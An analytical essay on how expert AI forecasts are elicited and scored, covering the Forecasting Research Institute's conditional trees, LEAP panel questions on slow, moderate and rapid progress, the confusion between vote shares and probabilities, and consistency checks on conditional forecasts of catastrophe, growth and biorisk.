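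The sceptics also expected AI to become highly capable. Their median chance of AI outperforming humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90 percent, against 88 percent for the concerned group. But when the organizers asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, and robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20 percent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, against the concerned group's 4 percent.

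### Conditional trees

The institute also tried to find better cruxes by interviewing experts. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts with the probability of a final outcome and branches at each earlier event, with a revised probability on every branch. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts and three superforecasters. The interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that were at least 10 percent likely and would change that estimate substantially.

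The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptics from the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute on each question, and the team used their answers to help choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. For comparison, they also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

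Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The method probably helped, but the ninefold figure overstates how much. The superforecasters who rated the interview questions had also helped select them, whereas the team chose the website questions for their popularity. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody wrote the website questions to be informative about extinction.

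One person's answer also had a large influence. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of something important, such as their bank accounts, elections or the internet. It scored 3.55 percent of the maximum on average, but one superforecaster's answer scored 25 percent, which leaves an average of about 0.5 percent for the other seven. That forecaster gave the event a 0.5 percent chance and would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. Leaving out that answer reduces the ninefold advantage to about sixfold, according to a rough calculation from the published averages.

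The averages can also mislead when combined. The superforecasters gave this event a 16 percent chance on average, and their average multiplier for the risk of extinction if it happened was 13. No individual could consistently hold both views, because a 16 percent chance of a 13-fold risk would by itself contribute more than twice the total risk.

Eleven concerned experts rated random subsets of the questions. They gave the highest score to whether the world would still lack an aligned general AI by 2070, at 14.7 percent of the maximum, while the superforecasters gave it 0.4 percent. Four to six experts rated each question, so such differences could be noise, though the adversarial collaboration found a similar split over alignment.

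### Do people know what would change their minds?

Crux scores are only useful if people can predict their own reactions, and conditional forecasts are hard to make. McCaslin and colleagues report that the superforecasters often began by rating extinction together with the crux as more likely than extinction overall, which is impossible. The analysts in Istanbul made the same conjunction error. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 20 percent chance and a crux a 30 percent chance can't consistently give the catastrophe more than a 67 percent chance if the crux happens, and the survey software asked people to revise answers that broke this rule. In the adversarial collaboration, the researchers didn't ask for a forecast if the crux doesn't happen, but calculated it from the other answers. This keeps the forecasts consistent, but participants might not have agreed with the result.

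People can also read a condition as a cause or as evidence. A new safety law might itself reduce the risk, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become frightening enough to force governments to act. Most participants seem to have considered what an event would reveal about the world, and they often disagreed about what that was. If the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, ten participants would raise their forecast of catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged.

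A list of shared questions may miss such disagreements. The LessWrong forum post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people often disagree because they see the world differently. It suggests borrowing the structure of another person's model and filling in one's own probabilities. This could expose a step that one side has never considered and that a shared list of cruxes would miss.

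In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters worked through 16 combinations of four leading cruxes. Two had roughly quadrupled their forecasts of extinction since the previous July, one from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether events in the meantime or the exercise itself changed the two forecasters' minds. The institute has since put the four cruxes to the public, along with forecasts of extinction conditional on each, in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

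Most of the cruxes have deadlines in 2030, so as of October 2026 they can resolve "yes" but not yet "no". The METR crux requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities, so an alarming incident would not settle it. One of the ten-minute questions, on AI solving new mathematical problems, may be close to a "yes" after the apparent solution of a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, depending on the question's exact terms. The sceptics had given it a 20 percent chance and the concerned group 10 percent. But it was a weak crux. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12 percent if it happened and 0.10 percent if it didn't, and the concerned group's was 20 percent if it happened and 23.75 percent if it didn't.

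McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking forecasters for new forecasts once the 2030 questions resolve, and comparing them with the forecasts they said they would make. If the two differ widely, the crux scores were a poor guide to what changes people's minds, even if the forecasters predicted every event well.

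## The LEAP panel's question on slow, moderate and rapid progress

In 2025, the first survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) described three possible states of AI in 2030, reflecting slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what share of panelists would, in 2030, choose each as the closest match. The institute reported the result for rapid progress as a "23% chance", although the survey hadn't asked how likely each scenario was. The institute later corrected the wording, but that couldn't change how panelists had read the question.

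### The panel

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three monthly surveys, or waves. Of these, 119 were policy researchers, 76 were computer scientists, 76 were from the AI industry and 68 were economists. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. LEAP looks for experts policymakers would be likely to consult, such as heavily cited scientists and staff at leading AI companies.

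Each wave has five or six questions, and panelists explain their answers in writing. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8, and it awards extra prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

The people who accept this work differ from those who decline. About 28 percent of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14 percent of those invited, and 8 percent worked at top AI labs, compared with 18 percent. The institute gives extra weight to underrepresented groups to correct for this, and its main results hardly change, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

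LEAP also provides more background than AI Impacts does, usually including a current figure. This helps panelists who don't know the figure, but an error in it could affect everyone. In Wave 3, the survey put the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI at 2 percent, and the median expert forecast 18 percent for 2030. A newer version of the underlying study implied a starting point of 4.1 percent. From there, a panelist who expected ninefold growth would have answered 37 percent, while one who had the final level in mind would still have answered 18. All panelists saw the same figure, so we can't tell from the data which kind of reasoning was more common.

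### Three versions of 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not people use it. A capability counts if an AI system can perform the task about as reliably as a professional in 2025, at a computing cost no higher than that professional's pay for the same amount of time.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI handles about half of the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI handles almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
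| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid improvements, but no revolutions | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | A novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, plus the film adaptation |
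| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Self-driving cars | None can drive everywhere a person can | Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can | On average 99.9% safer than human drivers, and able to go off-road |

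Each scenario combines so many predictions that hardly any future would match one exactly. The survey therefore asked what percentage of LEAP panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". In December 2030 the institute plans to put that choice to the panel, or to a new panel with a similar mix of experts, and compare the forecasts with the votes. (The institute has also used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios as assumptions for economic forecasts, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.)

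This is a form of intersubjective resolution, related to the reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament. It lets the institute reward accuracy on a question that no measurement could settle, because progress by 2030 might be uneven, with excellent AI programmers and clumsy robots. But it makes the right answer depend on who votes. The survey told panelists that 40 percent of the panel were computer scientists, but by the time of the launch report they made up 22 percent of the experts. This probably matters little, since LEAP has found only small differences between the professions so far.

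The experts' average forecast was that 28 percent of panelists would choose "slow" and 23 percent "rapid", which leaves 49 percent for "moderate".

### The closest of three

A future can match the rapid scenario best and still fall well short of it. On a hypothetical scale of AI progress with the slow scenario at 30, the moderate one at 60 and the rapid one at 90, any future above 75 is closest to the rapid scenario. Any future below 45 is closest to the slow one, including a future in which AI stopped improving in 2025. So even if the experts had given a 23 percent chance that the rapid scenario would be the best match, that would be their probability of passing 75, and their probability of reaching 90 would be lower.

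The institute left out this qualification when it announced the results in *Introducing LEAP* (2025). It reported a 23 percent chance of a rapid scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops cures for cancer. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that this contradicted the question's "best matching" wording.

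Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's first author, agreed that the results needed the qualifier and promised to add it. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant for the institute, also called the summary slightly inaccurate but didn't think this was a big issue. How much the inaccuracy matters depends on how likely the futures between 75 and 90 are, and the survey didn't ask about them.

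The same problem affects the slow scenario. The report described the 28 percent as the chance that progress would plateau near current levels. But on the imaginary scale, a panelist could expect progress to reach 40, well above the 2025 level and the slow scenario, and still choose "slow" as the best match.

### Votes and probabilities

The reported result would still have been wrong with "best match" added, because panelists had forecast shares of a vote rather than probabilities. Bouchard compared this to an election. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70 or 90 percent, but it is very unlikely to be 55 percent.

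Titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the same forum, worked through an example with a panel of 57. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. If it happens, she expects 49 panelists to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she still expects 13 of them to choose it, because the panel is fallible and leans slightly towards seeing progress as fast. The average number of votes she expects is

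0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3

Twenty-one votes is 37 percent of the panel, well above her 23 percent probability. (Titotal's figure was 20 panelists, or 35 percent.) But she expects either 13 or 49 votes, not 21, so her best answer depends on how the institute penalizes errors.

| Her answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 panelists | 298 | 8.3 |
| 21 panelists | 230 | 12.6 |
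| 49 panelists | 998 | 27.7 |

If the penalty is the square of the error, her best answer is near the mean of 21, because squaring penalizes large misses more heavily. If the penalty is the absolute size of the error, her best answer is the median, which is 13 panelists, or 23 percent. (Titotal gave 11 panelists, or 20 percent.) The 23 percent matches her probability of rapid progress only by coincidence. Under absolute error, her best answer would still be 13 panelists if she gave rapid progress a 1 percent or a 49 percent chance, but at 51 percent it would jump to 49 panelists.

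Bouchard ran into the same difficulty with a question about a volcano in Iceland. Suppose an organizer asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the volcano has erupted. The volcanologists will nearly all agree, so the result will be close to 0 or 100 percent. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51 percent likely should answer 100 if forecasts are scored by absolute error, and 51 if they are scored by squared error. Titotal reports that LEAP uses squared error. But the question referred panelists to a separate page for the scoring methods that the institute might use, and they also had three long scenarios to read. It seems unlikely that many of them worked out which answer would score best.

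Even if every panelist did, the institute could not recover their probabilities from the votes they predicted. Let *r* be the share of panelists that a forecaster expects to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *n* the share she expects if it isn't. If her probability of rapid progress is *p*, her best answer under squared error is

*a* = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *n*

and therefore

*p* = (*a* − *n*) / (*r* − *n*)

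The survey collected *a* but not *r* or *n*. With different assumptions about how the panel votes, the published 23 percent could correspond to very different beliefs:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 95% | 5% | 20% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 86% (titotal's example) | 23% | under 1% |

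The original figure would be right if the panel always agreed and was always correct, as in the first row, or if its errors in the two directions cancelled out. The last row could apply even to a panel of reasonable people, because they will split their votes if AI ends up somewhere between the moderate and rapid scenarios. A forecaster could be certain of that outcome and predict 23 percent for "rapid" without giving any probability to the rapid scenario as written.

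Murphy defended the use of probabilities by citing research on intersubjective scoring, which relies on the accuracy of crowds. In one sense he is right, because the average share of votes that a forecaster expects for "rapid" is also the probability that a randomly picked panelist will choose it. But that probability is about a panelist's opinion, and readers wanted to know about AI progress itself.

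Ezra Karger offered another defence, using the example of Bob, a panelist who will say that progress is rapid whatever happens. Karger argued that asking Bob what his peers will say separates his own view from the panel's and allows the institute to reward him for accuracy. Titotal replied that one question can't separate the two. Someone who answers 50 percent may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognize it, or may think that the panelists will vote at random.

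At least one panelist, David Mathers, misread the question. Mathers, an institute employee who hadn't helped design the survey, had cited the result in an argument with Bouchard. He later realized he had taken the question to be about the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. He largely withdrew his claim and called his mistake decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. If an experienced forecaster can misread it, many of the 1,400 members of the public probably did too. The institute dropped a Wave 3 question about AI in schools because so many people had misunderstood it.

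### How slow is slow?

Bouchard's original complaint was about the slow scenario. She considers the abilities it describes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and would have made the lowest scenario one with little or no progress. She argued that because the lowest option is so high, panelists may take it as the least progress they can reasonably expect, which would anchor their answers.

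Partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly across the options offered, is another reason for concern. With three options, an equal split gives one third to "slow", which covers every future with that much progress or less. With a fourth option, "less than any of these", an equal split would have given those same futures half. Adding it would therefore probably have lowered the forecasts for moderate and rapid progress, even among panelists who learned nothing from it.

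Tereick replied that panelists did have an option for a future with no progress, because "slow" would still match it best. He added that other questions in the survey allowed very low forecasts, and that a large framing effect would have distorted those answers too or made them visibly inconsistent with the answers to this question. The modest share for "slow" also suggested to him that most panelists didn't think that scenario's level of progress would be hard to reach. He conceded that the question might have included an option for progress slower than all three scenarios.

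His argument from the modest share is weak. As Bouchard pointed out, if 95 percent had gone to "slow", a defender could have said that panelists had seen through the framing. If either result can count as evidence against a framing effect, neither is strong evidence. Tereick's comparison with the other questions is more promising but hard to carry out, because those questions cover things like mathematics scores and driverless taxis, which are hard to match to one of the three scenarios.

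Murphy replied that some panelists had the opposite objection and thought the slow scenario had already been reached. Another commenter found this view baffling, given what the scenario requires of AI programmers and assistants. But Tereick thought most of the listed abilities were close to what AI could already do in 2025. The disagreement is partly about how much of a job AI does in the slow scenario. Tereick read the scenario as AI doing some of the tasks in various occupations, while Bouchard read it as AI largely automating that work.

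Bouchard argued that the slow scenario was too ambitious, citing a Metaculus forecast that a reliable, general household robot would arrive in mid-2032. This is fairly weak evidence, because the slow scenario requires only a slow robot that works in some homes and sometimes needs help.

Neither side's reading is obviously wrong, so the scenarios' ambiguity also affects the forecasts. A panelist who thinks AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025 and votes for "slow" expects hardly any change by 2030. One who reads the scenario as Bouchard does could cast the same vote while expecting enormous progress. The average of 28 percent combines both kinds of answer. When the panel votes in 2030, members may also disagree about which scenario matches the technology they have all watched develop.

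One commenter suggested defining slow progress as no significant improvement since 2025 and asking separately what AI can do now. Murphy said the institute had tested versions with a section on current abilities, but that a longer survey can make answers worse. He described LEAP as a portfolio of questions with different strengths and said this question wasn't designed to capture extreme outcomes.

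### The correction and titotal's alternative

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and the announcement. The new text says the average expert expects 23 percent of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. A copy of the report on another website still has the original wording, "23% chance".

Karger told titotal that the criticism was useful but did not greatly affect the report's results, because several pieces of evidence support each of its five main findings. Titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand. That seems right, because the finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies also rests on forecasts of specific developments. But few other questions in the first three waves asked about AI progress as a whole, so this number was likely to attract attention.

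Titotal proposed replacing the question with up to three simpler ones:

- **The forecaster's own belief:** how likely is slow, moderate or rapid progress?
- **The panel's verdict:** how likely is each scenario to be the panel's most common choice?
- **The panel's reliability:** if progress really is rapid, by the forecaster's own judgment, what percentage of panelists will say so? (The forecaster would answer the same question for slow and moderate progress.)

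With these answers, an analyst could distinguish a forecaster who doubts rapid progress from one who doubts the panel, and could also check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. In titotal's example, the forecaster would give rapid progress a 23 percent chance. She would expect 86 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happened and 23 percent if it did not. Together, these answers imply that she should predict a 37 percent vote for "rapid".

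Titotal says the institute could score the questions about the panel's verdict and its reliability. This is true of the verdict, but the reliability question is harder to score because it depends on what the forecaster herself thinks happened. The institute would have to ask her in 2030 which scenario had occurred, and she could improve her score by choosing the one for which she had best predicted the vote.

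The institute had already asked panelists for their beliefs directly, in the next question of the same survey. That question used the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Panelists gave the probability that AI would reach each level by 2040. This let the institute ask about AI's overall progress without a vote, but it meant that the institute couldn't pay for accuracy. It told panelists that it would never resolve the question and offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.

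### Wave 8

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the Richter question in Wave 8, in April and May 2026, about nine months after panelists first answered it. The institute could compare the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys.

| Average expected level of AI's impact by 2040 | Wave 1 | Wave 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
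| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The same people answered the same question, so neither new wording nor new panelists can explain the rise. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38 to 53 percent. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts on average, which fits their earlier tendency to underestimate AI progress.

Individual answers changed more than the averages suggest. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one. Some of those who lowered it may have had good reasons, but part of the movement in both directions is probably noise.

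The surrounding questions had also changed. In the published Wave 1 questionnaire, the Richter question comes straight after the three scenarios for 2030, while Wave 8 also included questions about AGI and the length of tasks AI can complete. People can answer an identical question differently when the questions around it change, so the comparison rules out an effect of changed wording but not of changed context. To measure the effect of context, the institute would have to randomize the question order within a wave.

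Wave 8 also included a new question about the panel's future opinion, this time asking for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists then gave a year for this majority agreement, assuming that it would happen at some point.

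This removes the ambiguity about votes and probabilities, because a majority either agrees or doesn't. It also lets panelists who doubt that AGI will ever arrive say so before giving a date.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of majority agreement before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast is a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. These three figures are easy to misquote because they leave out the 20 percent chance that the majority never agrees this century. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. The overall chances are approximate because the medians for the two parts of the question may come from different people.

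The question still combines beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. In another of titotal's examples, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. She thinks the panel's most common answer will be "rapid" with 90 percent probability if progress is rapid and 20 percent if it isn't. Her forecast of the panel's verdict is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

so even a correctly worded probability can be 13 points higher than her belief about AI. For AGI the difference could go either way. Panelists might refuse to agree that AGI exists because of one occupation in which AI still lags, or a majority might agree too early in a wave of excitement.

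### LEAP's own framing tests

In his exchange with Bouchard in November 2025, Murphy wrote that LEAP was including tests of framing and of the conditions under which people answer, and that the institute would share more later. As of October 2026, no results from these tests appear to be public, so there is still no direct measurement of how much the choice of scenarios changed the panel's answers.

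The institute could randomly give half of the experts the original three scenarios and the other half a set that begins with no progress since 2025. Assuming individual answers typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points, comparing two groups of 170 would give a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference between their averages. That would be precise enough to detect a shift in the 23 percent figure that would matter to most readers. In a second random split, the institute could ask half of the experts to predict the vote and the other half to state their own probability, to see how much the two answers differ.

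## Forecasts made conditional on a scenario

An organizer can ask panelists which of LEAP's scenarios for 2030 will come closest to the truth, or tell them to assume one scenario and forecast what would follow. The second approach lets people who disagree about the speed of AI progress compare their views on its effects.

Two economists might both expect the American economy to grow by 3 percent a year, and by 2 percent if AI doesn't progress rapidly. The first gives rapid progress a 50 percent chance and expects 4 percent growth if it happens, while the second gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 12 percent growth.

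0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3

0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3

Two forecasters can give the same overall forecast because two large disagreements cancel out. If an organizer tells both to assume rapid progress, one might answer 4 percent and the other 12. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk also collected conditional forecasts, but used them to find cruxes, the questions behind the participants' disagreement. More recent studies tell forecasters to assume a general state of AI, or one capability, and ask about deaths, growth and jobs.

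### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

LEAP's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. They gave one estimate assuming that the world in 2030 matches LEAP's slow scenario and another assuming that it matches the rapid scenario.

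| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid as a multiple of slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute's headline claim is that rapid progress would raise the risk "roughly 5x". That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the multiple is 12.5. The multiple may fall after 2030 because the scenarios describe AI only up to the end of that year. A world with slow progress until then could still get very powerful AI in 2040, so some of its danger would come later.

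In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. Experts' median forecast was a 62 percent chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, meaning an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

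Panelists also forecast the risk of catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid world, the experts' median forecast by 2100 was 15 percent, compared with 10 percent for AI alone. The institute calculated AI's share of each respondent's total, and the median share was 67 percent in the rapid world and about 30 percent in the slow one. If the 2 percent risk from AI in the slow world is 30 percent of the total, that total is about 7 percent. This leaves about 5 percent in both worlds for pandemics, nuclear war and other causes, so experts seem to treat AI as an addition to a fairly constant background risk. This is a rough calculation from medians, and some panelists doubted that the risks can be separated, because they expect AI to play a part in almost any catastrophe.

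The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from about $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress.

The result on democracy is harder to interpret. Two of the ten largest economies are authoritarian today, and in the overall forecast the median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040. For the rapid-progress scenario, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a roughly 25 percent chance of four or more. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a central estimate of the number and the second is the probability of a high number. To see how much rapid progress changes the forecast, readers would also need the probability of four or more in the overall forecast.

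### Growth and jobs

Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios in their study of AI's economic effects, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They invited 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, they were left with 69 economists and 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public.

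Economists on average gave slow progress a 38.6 percent chance, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. Superforecasters gave slow progress 45.0 percent and rapid progress 12.6 percent. Both groups were forecasting how a panel of experts would classify the AI of 2030. This wording avoids LEAP's confusion between probabilities and shares of a vote, but the answers still mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

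Participants then forecast the economy under each scenario. In the table, growth is the annual rate for 2045 to 2049. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, forecast for 2050. It was 62.6 percent in January 2025.

| Median forecast | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
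| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| US public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60% | 57.7% |

The groups' overall growth forecasts are within half a percentage point of each other, but their forecasts for the rapid scenario differ by up to 1.8 points. AI experts think rapid progress would add 2.3 points to annual growth, while economists think it would add 1 point. Many economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. No group forecast growth close to the 30 percent a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

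Karger and colleagues conclude from the spread of individual answers that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Only conditional forecasts can produce this kind of result, but it assumes that everyone pictures roughly the same thing when they read the rapid scenario. If economists picture different levels of AI capability, their disagreement about AI will look like disagreement about its economic effects. The written explanations gave some support for the assumption, but LEAP panelists and their critics have disagreed widely about how advanced the slow scenario is.

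### A virology test and two safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute used narrower conditions in a 2025 study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent.

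They then considered 13 possible AI capabilities. One was that AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at fixing problems with laboratory experiments. The median expert estimated that the risk would be 1.5 percent, five times the baseline, if AI did this by early 2026.

The study also added safeguards to one scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Without the safeguards, the median forecast of the risk was 1.25 percent. The median fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

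The test result produced a slightly higher figure than the influenza scenario. This is odd, because a world where half of all amateurs can make a live virus sounds much more dangerous than one where AI does well on an exam. The difference may be noise. Experts may also have taken the test result as a sign of broad ability in biology, whereas the other scenario mentions only influenza.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Working with the research group SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Once a condition comes true, the forecast that assumed it should replace the overall forecast, so the experts' own answers implied that the risk in 2028 was now closer to 1.5 percent than to 0.3 percent. The experts could reject that conclusion if they decided the test was easier than they had thought, but the original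 survey didn't test whether they would.

### Checking that the parts add up

The law of total probability says that an overall forecast must equal the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the chance of each scenario:

overall risk = P(slow) × risk if slow + P(moderate) × risk if moderate + P(rapid) × risk if rapid

Wave 9 also produced overall figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists the experts' probability of an AI-caused catastrophe as 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. It presents these as probabilities that experts gave when asked, which suggests that panelists answered an overall question directly. But it doesn't describe the procedure, so the institute might have calculated them from the conditional forecasts. If so, each person's overall figure would satisfy the law automatically, and the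 check couldn't show how well people reason.

The institute's Wave 9 summary gives no risk for moderate progress, so the law has to supply it. LEAP's own scenario figures are predicted votes, so the economists' average probabilities from the growth study are a safer choice of weights. If *m* is the risk under moderate progress by 2050, then

2 = 0.386 × 1 + 0.474 × *m* + 0.140 × 5, so *m* = 1.9

| | Slow | Moderate (implied) | Rapid | Overall |
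|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.27% | 1% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 1.9% | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 6.0% | 10% | 5% |

All three implied moderate figures fall between the slow and rapid figures, so the medians pass the test. But the test is easy to pass, because the moderate figure can be anywhere in that range. With these weights, any overall forecast for 2050 between 1.6 and 3.5 percent would have passed.

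The check rules out some combinations of beliefs. Suppose a panelist holds all three median views for 2030 and thinks moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress. She can't consistently give rapid progress more than a 24 percent chance, because her overall risk estimate would then exceed 0.3 percent even if moderate progress were no more dangerous than slow progress.

Group medians can also break the law when every member of the group obeys it. Here are three invented forecasters, with only two scenarios to keep the arithmetic short:

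| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 0.5% | 3% | 2.0% |
| Ben | 5% | 1% | 20% | 1.95% |
| Chloe | 20% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Median | 20% | 1% | 10% | 2.0% |

Each forecaster's answers are perfectly consistent, but the medians in the first three columns imply an overall risk of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 percent, while the actual median is 2.0 percent. The medians come from different people, and no one in the group gave all of them. The averages don't match either, since they imply 4.0 percent and the average overall risk is 2.5 percent.

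The same example casts some doubt on the "5x" headline, which divides one median by another. The ratio of the medians in the table is 10, but Ana multiplies her risk by 6, Ben by 20 and Chloe by 5, so the median forecaster multiplies it by 6. To find out what a typical LEAP expert thinks, the institute would have to calculate each expert's multiple first, as it did for AI's share of total risk.

Consistency should therefore be checked one person at a time. Karger and colleagues did this and let participants who failed revise their answers, which made little difference to the group results. Some subtler inconsistencies remained, because participants had also given ranges. Suppose an economist says there is only a 10 percent chance that growth will exceed 3.5 percent. She also gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and thinks that growth would then have a 50 percent chance of exceeding 4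 percent. Her last two answers imply at least a 20 percent chance of growth above 4 percent, which contradicts the first. When Karger and colleagues fitted curves to the economists' answers, 11 to 21 percent of the curves, depending on the question and date, were incoherent because the overall range was too narrow for the probability placed on rapid progress.

Some of the economists' medians look odd too. For annual growth in labour productivity by 2030, they forecast 2.0 percent under slow progress, 2.5 under moderate and 3.2 under rapid. Weighted by the probabilities they gave the scenarios, these average 2.4 percent. Yet their overall forecast was 2.0, the same as for slow progress, which they gave only a 39 percent chance. Rounding and the use of medians may account for the difference. Or people may base an overall forecast on the recent trend, which was 1.9 percent, and think through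 the effects of AI only when asked about a scenario. In that case, the economists' overall forecasts would be too low by their own reasoning, and the conditional ones would be a better guide to their views.

### A condition is also a clue

As in the adversarial collaboration, forecasters may treat a condition as a sign of what else is going on. A forecast for a world with rapid progress therefore doesn't measure what rapid progress itself would do, and an invented case shows how large the difference can be. Say there is a 50 percent chance of an arms race between governments. An arms race makes rapid progress more likely (40 percent instead of 10) and also makes AI more dangerous at any speed. Rapid progress itself exactly doubles the risk of catastrophe:

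| | No rapid progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| No arms race | 1% | 2% |
| Arms race | 4% | 8% |

A forecaster who assumes rapid progress should raise her estimate of the chance of an arms race to 80 percent, which makes her forecast 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 percent. If she assumes no rapid progress, the chance of an arms race falls to 40 percent, and her forecast is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 percent. Her two answers differ by a factor of 3.1, although rapid progress only doubles the risk. To recover the true effect, she has to hold the chance of an arms race at 50 percent in both cases, which gives 5 and 2.5 percent. Statisticians call this a back-door adjustment.

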